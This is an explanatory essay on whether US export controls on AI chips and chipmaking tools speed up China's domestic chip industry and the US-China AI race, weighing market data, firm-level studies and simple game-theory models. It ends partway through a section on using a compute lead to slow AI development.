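# Arguments that US AI export controls intensify the race with China

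## What the US chip controls restrict, and what it would mean for them to intensify a race

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before supplying certain goods, software or services abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. Their stated aim is to protect national security, and most backers also want to preserve an American lead in AI.

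Critics argue that the controls speed up the race they were meant to slow, because China tries harder to build its own chips when it is cut off from foreign ones, and the two governments grow more suspicious of each other. Supporters reply that China had set out to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and that the controls make doing so slower and more expensive.

### Why chips are a point of control

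Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, using enormous amounts of data. Running the finished model takes more calculation for every word it produces. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips do many thousands of the individual multiplications at once. People in the field call this processing power compute. A developer with weaker chips can use more of them, but pays for extra electricity, networking and engineering, and usually loses time.

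Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms now account for a growing share of AI progress, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But it accepts that the controls limit the compute Chinese companies have.

Washington can withhold chips because so few companies make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American company. The most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Most of the other critical chipmaking equipment comes from the United States and Japan. So much of this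 supply chain uses American technology that the US government also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with it, under its foreign direct product rules. The controls still depend on the cooperation of the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments.

Chipmaking equipment is easier to withhold than chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the machines are made in small lots and are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain. Chips are made by the million and are small enough to carry in a suitcase. In one case CSIS recounts, three men allegedly used false pretences to buy $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, and the servers then went to Malaysia.

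### The measures since 2018

The first measures targeted single companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks, and the department lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty. In May 2019 the department put Huawei, China's largest telecoms manufacturer, on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. TSMC could still manufacture Huawei's own chip designs, so in 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools.

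On 7 October 2022 the US widened its chip controls to target China as a whole, with new rules covering high-end AI chips, supercomputer parts and the equipment for making advanced chips. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties commercial AI companies closely to the armed forces, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* gives this as the reason controls could not single out the Chinese military.

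The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it combined high processing speed with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with a slower connection and much the same processing speed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists relying on connection speed among the rule's main errors, along with failing to foresee that developers could accumulate large numbers of weaker chips. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes how BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023 to close such gaps. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

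The US extended the controls again in December 2024. Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024) reports that the newly restricted items included 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, and that the US made 140 additions to the Entity List. Two new foreign direct product rules targeted American toolmakers that had been supplying China from plants in third countries. Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions as a reward for adopting similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

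Policy then changed direction several times, and Chatham House calls the whole record "inconsistent and mercurial". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20 by requiring licences, then said in July that it would grant them. Late in the year President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review, and the government imposed a 25% tariff on the sales.

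Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, at least for now. It sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, as saying in November that shipments had ended, but she did not say why.

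Chinese companies that could not import chips could also rent them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world to firms headquartered in China, a requirement that BIS restated in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The requirement did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres owned by firms headquartered elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described such remote access as "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical shipments.

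A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets chip rentals. BIS (2026) said that it brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, anyone who supplies advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get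 a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding stricter chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where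 their chips end up. The MATCH Act would tighten restrictions on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. None had become law by 4 December.

### Restricting supply and raising demand

All of these are supply-side measures, which limit a state's ability to obtain a technology, while demand-side measures reduce its desire for the technology. Nuclear policy uses both. The countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group restrict exports of reactor and enrichment equipment, and the American promise to defend Japan and South Korea gives those two governments less reason to want nuclear weapons.

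Critics argue that restricting supply raises demand. CSIS writes, in a paper on the limits of the controls, that they led China to double down on its "existing deeply subsidized development efforts". By calling the efforts "existing", CSIS concedes part of the supporters' case, because the controls can only have accelerated efforts that had already begun. The research firm Rhodium Group saw the risk early, describing the October 2023 rules in *All In* as a bet that time and innovation favour the United States even while China hurries to replace American technology.

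An embargo can increase China's demand for domestic chips without increasing its demand for advanced AI. If a Chinese company cannot buy from Nvidia, it will order from Huawei, and investors will put money into Huawei's suppliers. Any effective embargo creates this demand for substitutes almost automatically, even if China's leaders value AI no more than before. A much stronger claim is that the embargo persuaded them that advanced AI matters more than they had thought, so that they now want more of it. There is plenty of evidence of substitution, but it does not establish the stronger claim.

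### Three meanings of "intensify"

A race can intensify in three senses. China can devote more money, engineers and political attention to it. China can gain capability, and so narrow the gap with the United States or overtake it. Or the two governments can become more hostile and less able to cooperate, for instance on the safety of the systems they are building. Writers on both sides conflate these senses, and often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

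Export controls can increase China's effort in AI while reducing its capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that China spends 100 billion yuan a year on AI compute and gets 100 units. Controls then push buyers towards smuggled, downgraded or home-made chips, and each yuan buys only 40% as much compute as before. If China doubles its spending to 200 billion yuan, it gets 200 × 0.4 = 80 units, so its capability falls by a fifth even though its effort has doubled. A critic of the controls could correctly cite the doubled spending, and a supporter could correctly cite the 20 lost units. China would have to spend 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 billion yuan to get its original 100 units, and more than that to end up with more compute than it started with.

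The doubled budget also would not show that China wants compute more than before. If a yuan buys 40% as much compute, the price has risen by 150%, and doubling the budget buys 20% less compute than before. That response is normal for a necessity (a price elasticity of roughly −0.24), since buyers tend to spend more in total on something they badly need when its price rises, even as they buy less of it. To show that the controls made China want compute more, a critic would need to find spending beyond what the higher price explains.

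This calculation leaves out change over time, which is the basis of the critics' better argument. If part of the extra money goes into Chinese factories and the factories improve, a yuan might after some years buy 60% of what it used to, and 200 billion yuan would then buy 120 units. But without controls, China could also have bought a better foreign chip each year. Its compute should therefore be compared with what it would have had by now without them, which nobody can observe directly. We can conclude little from the growth in China's compute since 2022 alone.

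Loosening the controls can instead raise China's capability while reducing its effort. The Institute for Security and Technology judges that H200 sales improve China's ability to develop frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. The same sales might weaken the incentive to buy Chinese chips. Whether someone welcomes the sales could therefore depend on whether they worry more about China's effort or its capability this year.

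Hostility can rise regardless of the other two. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea soon afterwards, and each side agreed to suspend its measure, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Within a few weeks, the controls had been both a provocation and a bargaining chip, so their net effect on relations is hard to judge from any one episode.

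American officials appear to weigh the effect. When Trump was asked in November 2026 why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, he suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The remote-access rule came out the day Trump left for another meeting with Xi, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted it among the tests facing the truce between the two countries. Critics who stress this third meaning usually have in mind the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond in kind.

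### The camps

Some of the critics want to sell chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country". On this view, American interests are best served if China's developers stay dependent on American hardware. Nvidia's financial stake in the argument is a reason to check it carefully, but not to assume it is false.

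Other critics want the two governments to cooperate, especially on the dangers of advanced AI, and see the controls as an obstacle to any agreement. They agree with Nvidia that the controls backfire, but on little else. Selling China more chips would give it more compute and probably speed up its AI development, whereas many who favour cooperation want both countries to slow down. The CSIS paper that refers to doubling down belongs to neither group. It accepts the security case for denying China the best chips and calls for much larger public investment in the American industry.

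Supporters of the controls care mostly about capability. When the 2023 rules came out, a commentary from another Washington think tank, CNAS (2023), called an American edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" to leading in AI. Many in Congress think the controls are too weak, and the government's account of the November rule fits their concern. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's aim as making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips to train advanced models. A supporter can grant that the controls have made China spend more and still defend them, as long as China ends up with less compute than it would have had without them.

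## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

For decades the Chinese government pressed domestic companies to buy Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment, but most kept buying foreign products, which were better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls gave these companies a reason of their own to switch. A factory that depends on American tools may lose access to them and their spare parts the next time the US government changes its rules, so a Chinese tool that works less well but will still be on sale next year starts to look like the safer purchase.

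### How an embargo could help its target

Critics argue that the controls shift orders from Nvidia and American toolmakers to Chinese companies, which gain both money and practice. The practice matters because toolmakers find many of their machines' faults only when the machines run in a working factory. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how secure demand lets firms cut costs, pay for research and justify bigger plants. State money also becomes easier to obtain once chip supply is a matter of national security.

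Jensen Huang argues for keeping China dependent on American chips because tighter controls would speed it towards self-reliance, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) summarises his case. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) raises a similar concern about other countries. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and if its AI chips came close to American ones, customers there would have a strong incentive to buy whole AI systems from it. The commentary therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best.

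CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers held 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Their share is 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, the steps that remove and add layers of material on a chip. CSIS notes that most of the gains are probably in tools for older kinds of chip, which the US restricts much less.

The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But only production figures can show whether the industry has grown, because an embargo raises the Chinese companies' share even if they make no more chips. In an invented example, Chinese firms sell 40 chips in China and Nvidia sells 60. If the US blocks 50 of Nvidia's, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 80%, while China gets half as many new chips.

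### What China was already doing

Supporters reply that the Chinese state wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, points to the Big Fund, the state semiconductor investment fund that began in 2014, and to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 set a target of 30% Chinese-made equipment for one fairly advanced class of chip by 2025, and called for home-built extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before 2030. A 2006 plan had already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The ZTE ban, which Allen treats as the start of the modern controls, came only in 2018.

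This shows what the government wanted, but the critics' point is about customers, and some of Allen's own evidence supports it. In 2019 the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its operations. More than 800 people worked on it full-time, including suppliers' staff. No significant US export control applied to YMTC then, but the company acted because it feared future ones.

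Allen accepts that the controls made China want its own chipmaking equipment more, but argues that wanting it is not enough to produce it. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts. The controls introduced that month and in 2023 made both much harder to get, just as the toolmakers' customers became keener to buy Chinese equipment. Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls began, though the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and built a formidable electric-car industry without an American embargo to spur it.

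Allen's market data stop at 2023, when Chinese toolmakers had 9.6% of their home market by CSIS's count and about 15% by another estimate. The jump to 35% came later, and supporters of the controls have to explain it. Stockpiling may account for part of it. Chinese factories rushed to buy foreign tools before expected restrictions, which would have lowered the domestic share until the rush ended and the share rebounded. The figures in the two CSIS papers may also measure different things. Even so, a rise that large in two years fits the critics' account better than the view that China's push to build its own chip industry continued at its old pace.

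Critics also cite the size of the Big Fund's third phase. The fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second phase was 1.47 times as large as the first. If the third had grown by the same ratio, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was 15% larger than that, which looks like a modest acceleration after the 2022 controls.

This settles very little, partly because three phases give only two growth rates, too few to show whether a 15% excess is unusual. The second phase is also a poor baseline, because it came after the measures against ZTE and Huawei and may have been partly a response to them. If China would otherwise have raised only 138.7 billion yuan again in 2019, the trend without controls would have been flat, and the excess in 2024 would be about 205 billion yuan instead of 44 billion. The Big Fund is also only one form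 of state support, alongside tax breaks, free land and local grants.

### Evidence from individual firms

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had proposed to cover 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. To estimate the rule's effect, the paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 with similar firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

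Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell 89.5% from their earlier average, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' research spending rose 49.1% and their patent applications rose 41.3%. Patent applications in the related technologies more than quadrupled among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods.

That is the best evidence for the mechanism critics describe. But military relevance was the main reason for keeping a product on the list, so the affected firms might have received more state support anyway as China built up its armed forces. The increase was concentrated in firms that the state did not own, which makes this explanation less likely. It is also uncertain how far a result from 2007 applies to advanced chips, where a firm needs hundreds of specialised suppliers and the US has tried to cut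 off the foreign ones all at once.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found a different result for firms on the Entity List. It matched each listed firm with an unlisted one in the same sector that had a similar patent record. After listing, the sanctioned firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than their matches, or 14.0% fewer when adjusted for quality. The decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors, so the loss of foreign collaborators seems to have caused it.

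Studies of the Entity List disagree about its effects. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites four papers that found more innovation after listing, but its own analysis of company accounts from 2012 to 2024 found that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%. Listed firms did not, on average, go out of business. Some may have moved work to new affiliates, which the accounts would not show.

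The evidence on the firms' suppliers is more consistent. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese patents rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, but fell in the sanctioned fields and in those that depend on them. Crosignani and colleagues, whose work Albertson and colleagues summarise, found that Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other non-American ones. An embargo can therefore hurt a company such as Huawei while helping the Chinese firms that sell to it. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports an estimate that affected American suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value.

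None of these studies isolates the effect of the countrywide chip controls of October 2022. Those controls restricted both buyers and toolmakers, so the suppliers that gained in earlier episodes have this time lost some of their own foreign inputs.

### How many chips China can make

Growth in toolmakers' sales does not guarantee advanced chips. CSIS's localization paper criticizes the controls but accepts that those on equipment have, in the near term, kept China from moving past the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC was already mass-producing in 2018. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, a factory has to print the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and increases the risk of spoiling the chip.

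The same paper cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built its own extreme ultraviolet machine, using former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. If a Chinese company could manufacture such machines, that would remove the most important bottleneck. But ASML took more than a decade to go from its first prototypes to machines that customers used for mass production.

For now the shortage is severe. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, estimates that Huawei makes about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the gap in chip quality is widening. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that published product plans suggest the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. McGuire has a professional stake in the controls, but the chip comparison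 is easy to check because it rests largely on public specifications.

The critics could be right even though the gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips is widening. The controls could be making China's chips improve faster than they otherwise would, while Nvidia's improve faster still. But the widening gap does show that any acceleration has so far been too small to replace the foreign chips China lost.

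### Scarcity and DeepSeek

Critics also argue that scarce chips taught Chinese developers to manage with fewer. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3, which it released in December 2024. It had used the H800, one of the chips with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the compute cost, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how this encouraged people who thought efficiency had made the controls pointless.

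DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. Supporters of the controls can cite this as evidence that they work. Critics can answer that people rarely appreciate being forced to use fewer chips, and that DeepSeek's methods will remain useful after the chip shortage ends.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied language-model projects in the weeks around four US policy events. The weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project among developers the paper associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. Chinese research on efficient training and deployment also grew relative to American research after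 the 2022 controls.

The timing is suggestive, but the measurement is rough. The researchers inferred a developer's country from the hour of the day, with no category for Europe or India. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidises American factories. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the October 2022 controls, so interest in language models would have surged anyway.

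Even if a shortage of chips did lead DeepSeek to better methods, it published much of what it learned, and American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. Greater efficiency therefore improves China's AI capabilities without necessarily closing the gap with the United States.

### When Beijing turned the chips down

The partial US reversals of 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of whether the embargo drives Chinese self-sufficiency. If it does, lifting part of it should weaken China's push for it. When the US agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Beijing responded similarly to the H200. According to CSIS, the government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly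 planning to cap imports. China did approve some purchases, according to one Brookings commentary, but another Brookings piece reports that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to a Chinese company by mid-May 2026 because of Beijing's objections.

Critics see Beijing's refusal as a sign that the controls did lasting damage. They argue that China has learned Washington can cut off its chips and will not accept dependence again, whatever the US offers. Supporters conclude that China's drive for self-sufficiency never depended on the controls, since it continued when the US relaxed them. Beijing would refuse under either account, so its refusal does not show which one is right.

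Beijing already wanted Chinese chips before the controls, but it let its technology companies buy Nvidia's best products freely. The experience of being cut off is the most obvious explanation for why it later became more willing to make them do without Nvidia's chips. Washington's reversals over the H20 also gave a cautious government good reason to expect another.

Critics such as Huang and Brookings recommend selling chips to China to weaken its incentive to build its own, but the sales have not visibly done so. In November 2026 Emily Harding of CSIS said that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. Even if the controls caused China's drive to make its own chips, lifting them may not end it.

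The controls have made China's government much more committed to domestic AI chips than Chinese companies are, and the companies still want Nvidia's. They bought billions of dollars' worth under licence in the autumn of 2026, before Nvidia stopped shipping, and other Nvidia chips reached China illegally. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. From trade statistics alone, they put the value for 2026 at $11 billion or more.

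### How large the compute gap could become

Rhodium Group's December 2026 paper estimates how selling or restricting chips would affect the balance between the AI compute installed in the United States and the compute available to Chinese firms from any source. In the first scenario, Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the US withdraws the H200 licences and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access. Each scenario has one version in which China's own chip production grows slowly and another in which it grows fast.

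| US lead in compute in 2030 | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

At either rate of growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead than a deal does. But Rhodium pairs each policy with both growth rates, so it appears to treat Chinese production as independent of American policy, which the critics dispute. If the critics are entirely right, strict enforcement brings fast growth and a deal brings slow growth. The American lead is five times in both cases (the bottom right and top left cells). On these figures, the controls would have to turn slow growth into fast growth just to cancel their own benefit by 2030. The Chinese industry would then be larger, however, so the critics could expect the American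 lead in later years to be smaller than it would be under a deal.

How much those later years matter depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many who favour tighter controls argue that the United States has a limited window in which to use its compute lead, while Huang expects more ordinary development. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay matters most to those who expect the decisive period to come soon. Rhodium puts the American lead in 2027 at 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under a deal, and new Chinese factories would have had little time by then to change either figure.

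## Whether the controls make the two governments more afraid of each other

An American lead in compute can reassure officials in Washington but alarm officials in Beijing, who have to guess what the United States will do with it. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No higher authority protects states, so each arms for its own safety. The others can see the weapons but not the intentions behind them, so they arm too. All may end up less safe, even if none wanted a fight.

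Jervis argued that the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits may lose everything. It also gets worse when defensive and offensive steps look alike. Fixed forts cannot invade anybody, so building them causes neighbours little alarm. But tanks can hold a border or cross it, so a state that buys them purely for defence cannot easily prove it.

The AI chips that train a customer-service chatbot can also train a system that finds flaws in an enemy's software. When Washington blocks their sale to China, Chinese officials cannot tell from the refusal whether it wants to hold back China's weapons or its whole economy.

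It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect advanced AI to locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, which would undo its nuclear deterrent, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work. The paper adds that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

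### Safeguard or containment

American officials usually describe the controls as narrow. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called them "tailored measures" and denied that they were a technology blockade. BIS likewise presented the remote-access rule of November 2026 as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

But Sullivan had set a much broader aim in September 2022, three weeks before the first countrywide controls. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, still defends that aim. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, he said a larger lead over China is always better than a smaller one, for economic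 as well as military reasons.

Washington would find it hard to reassure China about an aim with no upper limit, because that aim would justify a wider gap even if China posed little threat. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Jervis describes how two states that both want only safety can frighten each other by mistake. But China's fear is partly correct, and clearer explanations from Washington would not remove it, because the controls do aim to keep China behind in a technology that both governments consider vital.

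### When fear can start a race

A simple game shows when such fear matters. Suppose each government either holds back from a race to build the most powerful AI or joins it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
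| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side does worst if it holds back while the other races. Each side's choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other racing. The expected payoff from holding back is 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p, and the expected payoff from racing is 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p. Holding back is better only if 4 − 4p > 3 − p, or p < 1/3.

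Suppose Beijing at first sees a 25% chance that the United States will race. For China, holding back then has an expected value of 3 and racing 2.75, so it holds back. New controls raise its estimate to 40%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so China races. The United States sees this and races too, although neither government wants a race any more than before. Each side gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

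Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because whoever builds the most powerful AI first can dictate terms to everyone else. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p whatever p is, so each side races regardless of what it expects the other to do. If the United States sold China chips to calm its fears, China would still race.

Much of the dispute over fear is about which of these games the two governments are playing. Critics of the controls tend to assume the game in which a government that races alone gets 3, while supporters tend to assume the one in which it gets 5.

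If the governments play the 5-point game repeatedly, a side that races gets 5 once and then, after the other retaliates, 2 in every later round, while mutual restraint gives each side 4 every round. Restraint is then worthwhile if each side can detect whether the other is racing and gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the present one. But someone who thinks the first superintelligence will settle matters for good does not expect a next round, so this reason for restraint does not apply to them.

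Supporters have a good answer even in the 3-point game, because the controls can also change the payoffs. Suppose a chip shortage lowers China's payoff to 2.5 if it races alone and to 1 if both countries race. China then does better by holding back as long as p is below 60%. If p were 40%, China would be more afraid than before the controls but would still hold back. However, the controls might tempt the United States to race, since it would be more likely to win against a weaker rival.

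### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they say Chinese leaders do not talk or behave, at least in public, as if they were trying to get there first. They draw on two earlier critiques, Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) and Grace Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024). They trace the talk of a race mostly to Americans, many in the technology industry, and warn that China may feel compelled to join if the idea takes hold.

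This is the 3-point game, with American rhetoric raising p. Both sides would then have less time to make their systems safe and more reason to keep their work secret. The paper also argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where TSMC is based, more likely to turn into war.

Chinese leaders' public statements are weak evidence of their plans, and supporters of the controls have another explanation for China's actions. McGuire says that without the controls, China would have put huge state subsidies into some of the largest data centres in the world. On this view, China is holding back because it lacks the chips.

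If China is still not racing after four years of controls, the controls have not yet pushed it into a race. Critics can answer that China will react once every government can see how powerful AI has become, which is plausible but makes their claim a forecast.

Rendall and colleagues mainly criticize talk of a race and do not try to measure the effect of the chip controls. They cite the repeated loosening of those controls, including the decision to allow H200 sales, as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials could take the tighter rule that came a month after the paper as a sign that the United States is now racing.

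### Whether Washington gave up a partner

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. On the podcast, he argued to McGuire that Washington had faced two dangers, that China might get powerful AI and that the technology might spread to terrorists and rogue states. He said Washington needed China's help with the second but gave up the chance of getting it by treating China as the enemy.

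Mallaby worries most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch a copy off. By contrast, Mallaby said, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off access when someone used their models in a cyberattack in Mexico. An American ban on powerful open models would achieve little while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. He therefore proposes a bargain like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let other countries have civilian nuclear power as long as they did not use it to build bombs. The United States and China would supply AI to countries that agreed not to release dangerous models.

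McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered joint management and rejected it. Officials thought the United States could gain a lasting lead, which seemed much safer, and they did not believe Beijing would cooperate in good faith. In his account, Chinese leaders see arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. He thought sharing would have ended with the United States giving its technology away. He added that because the best open models come from China, constraining Chinese AI is also a way to limit the spread of such models.

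Mallaby had just been to China, where he found company executives and academics debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. Those debates show an interest in safety, but not that the government would keep an agreement. McGuire had inside knowledge of how the government behaved, but also a stake in the policy. The administration decided not to make the offer, so nobody knows how Beijing would have answered.

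McGuire argues more convincingly that rivals can cooperate on safety without ending their rivalry. During the Cold War, the United States quietly worked with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which stop people from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Rendall and colleagues use the same case to argue that countries should share methods for keeping AI under control. Both sides of the debate can cite this precedent because the United States could share the locking technology without sharing the weapon itself. Chips are a harder case because the same chips can be used for both safety research and the AI race.

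### Using a lead to slow down

Some supporters believe the controls could make a race less frantic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would gain commercially from weaker Chinese rivals. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger of something going seriously wrong.

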